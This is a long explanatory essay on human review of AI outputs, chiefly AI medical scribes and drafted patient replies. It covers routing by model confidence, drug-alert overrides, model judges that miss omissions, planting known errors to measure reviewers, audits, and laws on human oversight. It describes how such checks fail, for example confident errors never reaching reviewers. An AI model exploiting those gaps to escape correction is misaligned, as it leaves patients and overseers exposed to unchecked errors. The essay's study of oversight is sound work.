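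A clinician who reads every draft also spends time on the ones she rejects, so the drafts she uses have to save enough time to make up for reading all of them. Suppose she takes ten seconds to read a draft and uses one in five. Each draft she uses then has to save her 50 seconds, after any editing and checking, for her to break even. If she uses only 12% of drafts, each one she uses has to save her about 83 seconds.

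Many replies take less than a minute to write. A doctor can type "Yes, you can take it with food" in a few seconds, so a draft saves her a few seconds at most. A message that says only "Thank you" needs no answer, so a draft just gives her more to read. Drafts are more likely to help with long answers that need little checking, such as an explanation of how to prepare for a scan.

One trial in the review fits this account. Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies by primary care physicians. Physicians with access to drafts spent significantly more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were significantly longer. The longer replies might help patients.

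Drafts may instead save time when every question needs a full answer. In a simulated study of questions about eye disease, retina specialists estimated that editing a draft took them less time than writing an answer. The study didn't include any questions that could be answered in five words.

Like a clinician reading someone else's signed note, a patient who receives a reply from her doctor's office usually can't tell how much of it a machine wrote. In one of the reviewed studies, patients couldn't tell whether a human or an AI was the author for 76% of the messages. If the clinician misses a wrong instruction, the patient may follow it because she thinks her doctor wrote it.

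### Lighter work and saved minutes

Drafts can make work feel easier without making it faster. Hu and colleagues describe a pilot with 162 clinicians in which the time spent reading and writing messages didn't change, but scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly. In another study, 72% of surveyed clinicians thought drafts could reduce their mental effort, but only 41% thought drafts could reduce their time on messages.

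These reports are believable, because editing a polite draft to an angry patient may be less tiring than starting from a blank page, even if it takes just as long. But only 73 people in the pilot completed the survey, and those who liked the drafts may have been more willing to answer. We also can't infer how many errors respondents caught from how burdened they felt, since a tired doctor who checks less will also find her work lighter.

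The evidence of time savings is stronger for scribes. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) describes an evaluation, promoted by NHS England, of more than 17,000 patient encounters. Appointments were 8.2% shorter, and clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients and saved two to three minutes per consultation. In the 2025 survey of British GPs, 80% of scribe users said they spent less time on documentation and 70% said their mental load had fallen.

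Hassey and Gooch, who are doctors, don't dispute that AI scribes save time, but they argue that a scribe may take away moments in which clinical thinking happens. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports researchers' warning that scribes may also deprive clinicians of chances to learn clinical reasoning. If writing a note helps a doctor remember the consultation, a scribe would weaken the memory she needs to check its draft, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

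The time savings also limit how thoroughly a doctor can check. A doctor with 20 patients saves 40 minutes to an hour a day, at two to three minutes per consultation. Reading all 20 transcripts at six minutes each would take her two hours, and reading just half of them would use up all the time the scribe saved.

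## Ways to organise the checking

Few people have time to check every output thoroughly, so whoever sets up checks on a nearly automated system has to choose which outputs a reviewer sees and what help the reviewer gets with them. They also need a way to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

### Sending people the cases where they help most

Routing means deciding which outputs a person sees and which go through unchecked. An obvious rule is to send people the cases where the machine is least sure. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that the choice should also depend on how likely the person is to be wrong. Their triage score for a case is the person's chance of error minus the machine's. The machine handles the cases with the highest scores, and people handle the rest.

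Suppose an AI scribe writes 100 statements of each of three kinds, and the doctor has time to check only one kind.

| Kind of statement | Wrong if nobody checks | Wrong after the doctor checks | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark the patient mumbled | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Whether the doctor examined the knee | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| A blood pressure copied from the monitor | 2 | 5 | −3 |

If the scribe's confidence matches its error rates, it is lowest for the mumbled remarks. But the doctor didn't hear those either, so checking them would leave all 62 errors in place. Checking the statements about the knee would leave 44 errors. Checking all three kinds would take three times as long and leave 47, because the doctor would sometimes replace a correct blood pressure with one she had misremembered.

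Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors got about 5.5% of the photographs wrong and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the work between them in the best way lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Only about 5% of the images were ones on which doctors were less likely than the algorithm to make a mistake, but giving the easy images to the algorithm also freed doctors' time, so more doctors could look at each hard one.

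Routing by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the algorithm, though by a smaller margin. It picked out 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors. When the researchers trained extra software to predict both kinds of error, that share rose to 44%.

The doctors in this study graded each photograph without seeing the algorithm's answer. A reviewer who sees the answer may accept its mistakes, so a clinic that wanted to use the triage score would have to measure how often its doctors are wrong when they can see the answer.

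Routing works only as well as the signal it relies on, and accurate systems don't necessarily have good signals. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers then worked out how many of the least confident answers a clinician would have to review for at least 76% of the final answers to be right.

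On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to meet the target, humans had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, or 147 and 111 of the 375 cases reserved for the final test. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence made this distinction.

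No clinicians reviewed answers in this test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They calculated that the arrangement would still meet the target if reviewers were right 67.7% of the time with Sonnet 5 or 80.5% with GPT-5.4. In the experiment described earlier, nurses and physicians judging a language model's recommendations made the right choice in 66% of cases, which is below both thresholds. Wrong recommendations were unusually common in that experiment, but wrong answers are also unusually common among the cases that routing sends to people.

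The main weakness of routing is that people never see the errors the machine makes with high confidence. In the half of cases where Sonnet 5 was most confident, 16% of its answers were wrong. Those mistakes made up about 30% of all its errors (38% for GPT-5.4), so a clinic that reviewed only the other half would miss them however careful its doctors were. Google's Gemini models gave a confidence of 100% on up to 73% of cases, so their scores can't be used to decide which of those cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

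Omissions are also a problem, because a scribe has no confidence figure for a sentence it didn't write. Routing does at least give the reviewer more errors to find, which should weaken the prevalence effect. About 39% of the answers were wrong in the half of cases where Sonnet 5 was less confident.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

A warning alerts a person to a possible problem but leaves the decision to her. Prescribing software, which can give frequent warnings, shows an alert when a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another. She can then change the order or override the alert.

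In 2020, doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts, or 92.2% (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) also reports that prescribers override most of these alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook true alerts too.

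A high override rate doesn't prove that this has happened. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software raises alerts on nine of them and on 99 of the 990 safe ones. A doctor who heeded the nine true alerts and overrode the rest would override 92% of the 108 alerts, the same rate as in Medina, while one who overrode every alert without reading it would have a rate of 100%.

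The reasons the Medina doctors gave also suggest that many read the alerts. In 33% of overrides they said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27% that they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did what they said, these doctors were following the advice while still prescribing the drug. But a doctor in a hurry may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest.

Researchers have tried to settle the question by judging whether each override was appropriate. In 23 studies published between 2000 and early 2019, the share they considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. It was 63% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. These ranges are too wide to support a general conclusion about doctors who override alerts, so a hospital would have to examine its own alerts.

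Some alerts keep their effect for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 of these alerts, or 63%. They overrode 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign that overriding was becoming more habitual. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had already taken a drug of this kind, but only 4% when the patient had not. Whether or not the overrides were wise, clinicians were clearly not dismissing the alerts automatically.

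*The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* describes a sample of 46,212 medication alerts from another Saudi system, where acceptance was higher still. Physicians accepted between 71% and 78% of the alerts, depending on the type of visit.

Accepting alerts matters only if patients benefit. The article on false allergy alerts cites reductions of up to 81% in medication errors among hospital inpatients. However, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for studies up to the end of 2024, calls the effect of interaction-checking software on patient outcomes unproven.

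A scribe that underlines doubtful phrases would have the same problem. If it underlined three phrases in every note, and one note in ten had a real error among them, 29 of every 30 underlined phrases would be correct. Red marking helped people notice wrong cargo figures in the car-buying experiment, but the marked figure really was wrong and participants had only a few comparisons to make.

### A second machine as the checker

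Vendors often use a second language model to look for mistakes in what the first one wrote, because software can read every note and doesn't get bored. In their companion to the census of scribe notes, Fox and colleagues tested how well these model judges work. They made 500 pairs of notes, each pair identical except for one error. A judge scored both versions against the transcript, and the researchers measured how often it gave the flawed version the lower score, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

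Eight simple judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed note contained something added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it left something out. A checking tool that the lead author's company uses scored 0.52 on omissions.

These scores overstate how well the judges would work in a clinic, which never has a perfect version of the note for comparison. When given only one note, the best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some judges that gave a pass or fail flagged over 40% of notes with omissions, but also flagged about 32% of complete notes.

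Fox and colleagues tried rewording the instructions, asking the judges eight times and having software search for better prompts, but none of these made the judges usable for detecting omissions. They say this is because a model can compare an invented sentence with the transcript, but has no sentence to compare when something is left out.

Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with many small ones, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" The researchers tried it in two forms.

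| | A separate check for each fact | One long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the doctor receives | The missing fact and how serious it is | A score |

The list alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement. When a judge had the list but still gave a single overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When it gave a separate verdict on each fact, the result was 0.79. A note missing one of 38 facts still looks nearly complete, so its overall score barely changes.

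The more expensive method catches fewer omissions but gives the doctor much more useful information. She can check in a few seconds whether the note records an allergy, but if she has only a low score, she has to reread the whole note.

Neither method kept its low false alarm rate on notes that commercial scribes had written. On 261 of these notes, the separate checks flagged 22.4% of the apparently complete ones, and the long prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been right, because the census used a strict standard and may have cleared notes with real omissions. After the researchers reset its threshold, the long prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others.

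At those rates, and with omissions in 15.4% of notes as in the census, 1,000 notes would produce about 94 flags, about half of them correct. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would get about two flags, few enough to take seriously. But about 104 notes with omissions would have no flag, and she might read those less carefully because the second machine had passed them, much as the breast-screening readers missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

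### Errors that both machines share

Two checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes often aren't independent, because both checks use the same evidence. Suppose an AI scribe gets 20 notes wrong, 15 because it summarised badly and 5 because it misheard a word. A model that compares the notes with the transcript catches 80% of the bad summaries, leaving three. It catches none of the five notes with misheard words, because the transcript contains the same mistakes. A second, equally good model that checked the summaries independently against the same transcript would cut the three to 0.6 on average, but it would also miss the five. Together the two checks would miss 28% of the errors, seven times the 4% calculated above.

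Using a second model from another company doesn't solve this. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a Gemini model as the judge, it scored about 0.95 on added or altered content but only 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. Every method that could be used in a clinic also performed poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate checks flagged none and the long prompt flagged four.

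Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also warn that checkers often have the same information as the system they check. They examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of these runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model read and classified the runs, so the study relies on the kind of machine judgement it examines. Still, it suggests that adding another agent to a conversation helps little unless that agent's job is to look for contradictory evidence.

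A second machine is therefore most useful when it has different evidence. A checker for scribes could listen to the recording again or compare the medicines in the note with the pharmacy's list. For an email summary, a checker could extract every date from the original and make sure each one appears in the summary. This would catch the deadline missing from the summary of the landlord's letter, and it doesn't require a language model.

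### Planting known errors

None of the designs so far measures how many errors the person catches. An organisation can measure this directly by planting errors, because it knows where they are. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. If a scribe gets 20 of every 1,000 notes wrong, she would miss between about 6 and 11 of those 20.

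Fifty errors are enough to show that a check is weak but not to show a small improvement. If the reviewer caught 35 of 50 after some training, the improvement could easily be luck. A clinic that planted an error in one draft in 100 would need 5,000 drafts to reach 50 errors, which is 250 working days for a doctor with 20 patients a day. Ten doctors could produce the same number in 25 days, but their combined result might hide one doctor who caught almost nothing.

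Planting errors more often gives an answer sooner, but it makes errors less rare, so the reviewer may catch more of them than she normally would. This is an advantage if the planting is permanent, since bursts of common targets helped people find rare ones in the baggage experiments.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Suppose a doctor catches 90% of wrong ages and 30% of omissions. In a test with 40 wrong ages and 10 omissions, she would catch 78% of the errors. If her scribe's real errors were 10 wrong ages and 40 omissions, she would catch only 42% of them.

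Realistic omissions are hard to make. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, AI models that checked the result accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A doctor who noticed only the awkward wording might get credit for spotting the omission.

Errors that researchers create may also be easier to find than others. The best of the simple judges scored 0.94 on content that the researchers had added or altered, but 0.83 on physician-labelled errors in a separate collection. The second task was also harder because its texts came without a transcript.

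If a doctor misses a planted error in a live record, it becomes a real error. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the other 20 could include a false penicillin allergy. A clinic could avoid this by changing only what appears on the screen, as Anthropic did with its planted commands. It would show the doctor an altered draft, restore the correct text when she signs, and immediately tell her what it had changed.

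Planting errors isn't completely safe. A doctor may already have changed a prescription because of a false dose, and the software has to keep her genuine corrections when it restores the text. A clinic should therefore avoid planting anything a doctor might act on before signing, or use old consultations in a separate exercise. The doctor knows she is being tested in an exercise, though, and can no longer rely on her memory of the patient. Doctors should know that the clinic plants errors, but not when, because otherwise they may blame the scribe for mistakes it didn't make.

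### How many outputs to sample

An audit needs no deception, because the errors it finds are real, but it needs a large sample when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%, an auditor has to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 outputs would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. If the auditor found one error, the same sample would show only that the rate is below about 0.16%, at the same confidence level.

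Checking 3,000 notes would take 300 hours if each transcript takes six minutes to read. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If she misses half of them, finding no errors in 3,000 notes shows only that the error rate is below about 0.2%.

Much smaller samples are enough for common errors. If an auditor finds 15 wrong notes in 300, the error rate is probably between 3% and 8%, which is precise enough to reject a scribe that its vendor describes as 99% accurate.

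A small sample can also make an arrangement look better than it is. In tests by Chatrath and colleagues, a system called GLM-5.2 seemed to reach the 76% target when people reviewed only 10.9% of cases. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but with 375 cases the researchers couldn't rule out a figure as low as 72.5%, so they did not count it as a pass.

An auditor can estimate the catch rate without planting errors by checking both drafts and signed notes. Suppose the auditor finds errors in 40 of 2,000 drafts and 16 of 2,000 signed notes. The doctors have apparently removed 60% of the errors, assuming they added none of their own. To make this comparison, the clinic has to keep the original drafts and the transcripts or recordings that show which version is right.

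Samples have to include outputs that no person or warning has flagged. Only a random check of the cases that routing sent through without review can show how many confident errors they contain. Gaube and colleagues call this sort of work systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs as they appear. Different people may do the two jobs. In their hospital example, frontline doctors correct individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's performance.

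### Changing the reviewer's task

Designers could also have the reviewer make up her own mind before she sees the system's draft, so that she doesn't anchor on it. The evidence for this is mixed. Deciding first makes people less likely to agree with the system, but the luggage-screening participants who inspected a bag before seeing the advice still mostly did worse than the system alone. Someone who has already reached an answer may defend it against better advice.

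Deciding first also takes a long time when the output is a whole note, because the doctor would have to write one herself. She could instead take 20 seconds after each appointment to record the diagnosis, any change in medicines and what she examined, which would take less than seven minutes a day for 20 patients. She could then check the draft against her list. Similar lists helped the model judges find omissions, but it is uncertain whether they would help doctors as much.

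Linking each sentence of a draft to its source makes checking faster. If a note has 30 sentences and following a link takes five seconds, checking them all takes two and a half minutes, about the time a scribe saves per consultation. If five of those sentences cover doses, allergies and examinations, checking only those takes 25 seconds. The link should lead to the source's original words rather than the model's explanation, because people who read a model's explanation of its answer became less likely to notice errors.

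Links do little to reveal omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. Clinicians in the review study missed about half of the omissions even with the whole source beside them. Software could highlight the parts of a transcript that no sentence in the note uses, but most of a consultation doesn't belong in the note, so the doctor would have to read a lot of irrelevant highlighted text.

Limiting how much each person checks should help checkers who are rushed or tired. Anthropic's testers stopped a smaller share of the planted commands that came late in a session, and a break helped people in Mackworth's clock test. But more time isn't always enough, since people didn't get better at finding rare targets in baggage images when they responded more slowly or searched in pairs.

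Some indirect evidence supports rotating duties. People in the flight simulator noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied, but the experiment changed the machine's behaviour, not the person's job, so it only hints that variety keeps people alert. Rotation could also preserve skill if one of the duties is doing the work unaided, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists reviewed an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or learning which mistakes the system tended to make and looking for those.

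Reviewers also wanted to contribute to the grading and to talk to other reviewers. The researchers didn't measure how many wrong grades anyone caught, so a more satisfying way of working may not be more accurate. For example, a reviewer can spend an interesting quarter of an hour deciding whether a borderline answer deserves six or seven points, while the system confidently gives full marks to a wrong answer.

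## Does requiring a human reviewer make a system safe?

Many laws and hospital policies require a person to review a machine's output, but few specify how many errors the reviewer has to catch. The argument for these rules has five premises, each true only in some settings.

| Premise | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs reach the reviewer | A doctor sees every drafted note before it enters the record. | An email user rarely opens the folder where the filter has put a good message. |
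| She pays attention to them | An auditor sets aside an hour to check a few notes. | A doctor approves drafts between appointments after weeks without finding an error. |
| She can recognise the error | A doctor knows that she never examined the patient's knee. | A searcher has no idea what year the museum opened. |
| She has the time and authority to change it | A doctor can retype a wrong dose before she signs. | An administrator can't release an invoice if Microsoft's verdict overrides her firm's settings. |
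| Her changes do more good than harm | A doctor checks the pharmacy's list before she corrects a drug name. | A doctor replaces a correct blood pressure with one she has misremembered. |

The first four premises together determine the catch rate. Suppose 90% of wrong drafts reach the doctor, she reads 90% of those carefully, recognises the error in 90% of the ones she reads, and has time to fix 90% of the errors she recognises. She would correct only about 66% of the wrong drafts, even though each step succeeds 90% of the time. Her false corrections could cancel some of that benefit.

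Even if a rule requires a doctor to review every draft and gives her the authority to change it, she may not notice that an allergy is missing.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. Another 14 stress that officials are free to depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

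Green thinks none of these approaches works. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without thinking. Officials who are free to overrule software often do it badly. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges have frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail before trial. None of the policies that call for meaningful involvement defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the software and weigh all the relevant information, but Green cites evidence that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

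Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when deciding sentences. The program estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. The court was worried about errors and bias in such scores, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If scores do change sentences, the court's worries remain, and he doubts that judges' discretion can deal with them.

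Green also criticises the idea that frequent overruling is a sign of good oversight. European and British data protection regulators have warned that if people agree with software too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. Green replies that an agency should improve or stop using software that needs overruling so often. The rate of overruling is also misleading for accurate systems, as it was for the coding agent's requests. Someone who changed one in ten of an accurate system's drafts at random would look much more independent than a perfect reviewer.

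Green opposes letting government software run without human oversight. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For other high-stakes uses, an agency would have to publish a written case before adopting the software, showing that it is suited to the decision and accurate enough for the stakes. The agency would also need evidence that people can carry out the planned oversight, ideally from experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the work. The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the plan. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

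Green assumes that oversight is ineffective until somebody shows otherwise, so a hospital that followed this approach couldn't count its doctors' review of an AI scribe's drafts as a safeguard without evidence that it works. To get that evidence, the hospital might plant errors in the drafts during a trial and publish the catch rate before it bought the software. It would also have to repeat the test as the vendor updated it.

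Green's claim that people can't reliably catch a machine's errors fits search answers rather well, but it is too pessimistic for some medical notes. Many of the tools he discusses predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will be arrested next year, which a judge can't look up. A doctor checking a note can often look up a dose or remember whether she examined a knee. Green also acknowledges that the call workers in Allegheny County overruled many wrong scores.

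### Whether a weak check is better than none

One reply to Green is that even a weak check can prevent harm. Suppose a scribe gets 30 of every 1,000 notes wrong and doctors catch half of them. A hospital that abolished the check for being unreliable would let another 15 wrong notes into its records. Patients are better off with the check as long as false corrections don't do more harm than it prevents.

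A hospital deciding whether to buy the scribe needs to compare the reviewed drafts with the notes its doctors write themselves. If the doctors get 10 of every 1,000 notes wrong on their own, using the scribe with the check would raise that number to 15. If the hospital would not have bought the scribe without a promise that doctors would review its drafts, the promise would have led to five more wrong notes per 1,000. The check reduces the scribe's errors, as its defenders say, but relying on it would have made the records worse, as Green would expect. The time saved might still justify the extra errors, but the hospital should know about them when it decides.

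People also do more than catch errors. A patient whose record wrongly says he has diabetes needs someone who can listen to him, explain how the entry got there and delete it. Green objects that a right to human review after the event helps only people who know about it and can use it, and that corrections can be slow. A doctor who signed the note without reading it also can't explain much. Still, the need for appeals is a good reason to have someone available to patients. That job is different from approving every output and may need far fewer people.

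Anyone who wants to remove the reviewer also needs evidence. Showing that the reviewer catches few errors isn't enough, because the reviewer may be useful in other ways. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. A doctor who misses most of an AI scribe's errors might still be able to write her own notes when the software stops working.

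Gaube and colleagues also treat human oversight as one layer of protection among several, since it can't deal with every risk. On this view, a hospital can keep a weak check as long as it doesn't use it as an excuse to neglect the other layers. Their framework requires the hospital to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it, so telling every doctor to "review AI output carefully" isn't enough.

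### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person in charge of an automated system can be blamed for an accident even if they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Bainbridge would have known some of her cases, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that should have helped to cool the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in one of the main tanks, so operators judged it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily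 on human error in a front-page headline.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles because the computer treated the reading as invalid, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

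Elish accepts that these operators and pilots made serious mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error, not the designer's. She points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's error. A scribe's vendor has a similar defence, because the product was only supposed to write a draft.

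A doctor who signs a wrong note is sometimes in this position. If the draft describes an examination she never did, it is reasonable to blame her as long as she had time to read it, because she knew the truth and could have deleted the sentence in seconds. But if the scribe misheard a drug name and the hospital keeps no recording, she might compare the draft with the transcript and find nothing wrong. Although she signed the note, the vendor is responsible for how often the software mishears, and the hospital decided not to keep the recording.

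A doctor's control over an AI scribe's notes also depends on her schedule. HealthDay (2026) quotes a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente who worries that managers will schedule more patients because they expect the software to save time. Kaiser says it doesn't require clinicians to use AI. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and a scribe saves her 50 minutes. If her clinic fills 45 of those minutes with three more appointments, she has five minutes left for extra checking, or about 13 seconds for each of her 23 notes.

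The London man's false diabetes record shows how easily people can explain an error only by the actions of the person closest to it. The NHS representative's account of a distracted checker may be true, but it doesn't explain why the software invented the illnesses or why the uncorrected version was so easy to save.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the New York Times blamed the computer in a headline. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Errors in medical notes may also emerge slowly, but if the hospital has deleted the draft by then, investigators may be unable to tell whether the scribe or the doctor made the mistake.

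### The case for sign-off

There are still good reasons to hold the doctor responsible. Unlike the vendor, the doctor was at the consultation. Software can't lose a licence or apologise to a patient, and Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't be accountable in the same way. The patient knows from the signature whom to ask, and having to sign gives a qualified person a reason to read the note. If the doctor, the hospital and the vendor shared responsibility equally, each might leave the checking to the others.

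Doctors already answer for letters that their assistants type, and Manitoba's medical regulator applies the same rule to notes that software drafts. In a paper on physicians who use AI, the Medical Board of California (2026) refers to the standard of care (broadly, what a reasonably careful doctor would do) "under the facts and circumstances at issue". That standard could distinguish a doctor who signed a note without reading it from one who read it carefully and missed a misheard name, but only if someone can find out which the doctor did.

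The threat of blame can make a doctor read more carefully, but it can't give her information she doesn't have. Green suggests a sensible compromise in which operators shouldn't be completely immune, but their responsibility should depend on whether the organisation should have used the system at all and whether anyone could reasonably be expected to oversee it. A doctor can be held responsible for signing a record of an examination that never happened, and the vendor can also be held responsible if its software keeps inventing examinations.

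Organisations can blame the operator even when the system's faults are well known. In a case Green describes, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigating and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have checked the match properly, but the chief had given them a system whose matches they would nearly always have to reject.

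### Three laws that mention human review

Green quotes Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities have said that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". In 2020 the British regulator wrote that Article 22 can still apply to a decision that a person has "rubber-stamped". A record showing that someone clicked "approve" is therefore not enough to determine whether a decision was solely automated.

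The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

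Being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 article, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The article also describes the awareness requirement as difficult to enforce. An inspector can check whether a hospital warned its staff about automation bias, but not whether a tired doctor remembered the warning.

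These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, applies to clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must tell patients that AI generated the message and explain how to contact a person (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message (copy of the law published by Sidley, 2024). The law also doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills (National Law Review). Physicians who break the rules come under the jurisdiction of their medical board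 (Medical Board of California, 2024).

The exemption is based on the assumption that a provider's review protects patients at least as well as telling them about the AI. Suppose patients notice 30% of the errors in messages labelled as AI-generated, but only 10% in messages they think their doctor wrote. A reviewed message without the label would be safer than a labelled message nobody reviewed only if the provider caught more than about 22% of the errors. A conscientious doctor should manage that, but one who skims might not. Clinics could avoid the problem by reviewing the message and keeping the label.

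The three laws apply to very little of the checking in email and search. The table gives the most likely position for ordinary uses.

| | Mail filter | Search answer | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, but software that screens job applications could be covered | No | Possibly, if the scribe counts as a medical device |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Rarely, because a misfiled message seldom has a legal or similarly serious effect | Rarely, because the answer doesn't decide anything about the reader | Rarely, because a note isn't usually a decision and a doctor approves it |
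| AB 3030 | No | No | Not for notes, but it covers letters and messages to patients unless a provider reviews them |

A German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews. Liability for wrong answers gives a company a reason to reduce its error rate, which readers can't do, and it doesn't require anyone to review each answer.

### What British and American regulators decided about scribes

Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on scribes, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, on 29 July 2026. Under the guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft a letter or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, even if a clinician reviews the suggestions. A scribe that saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's approval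 is also a medical device.

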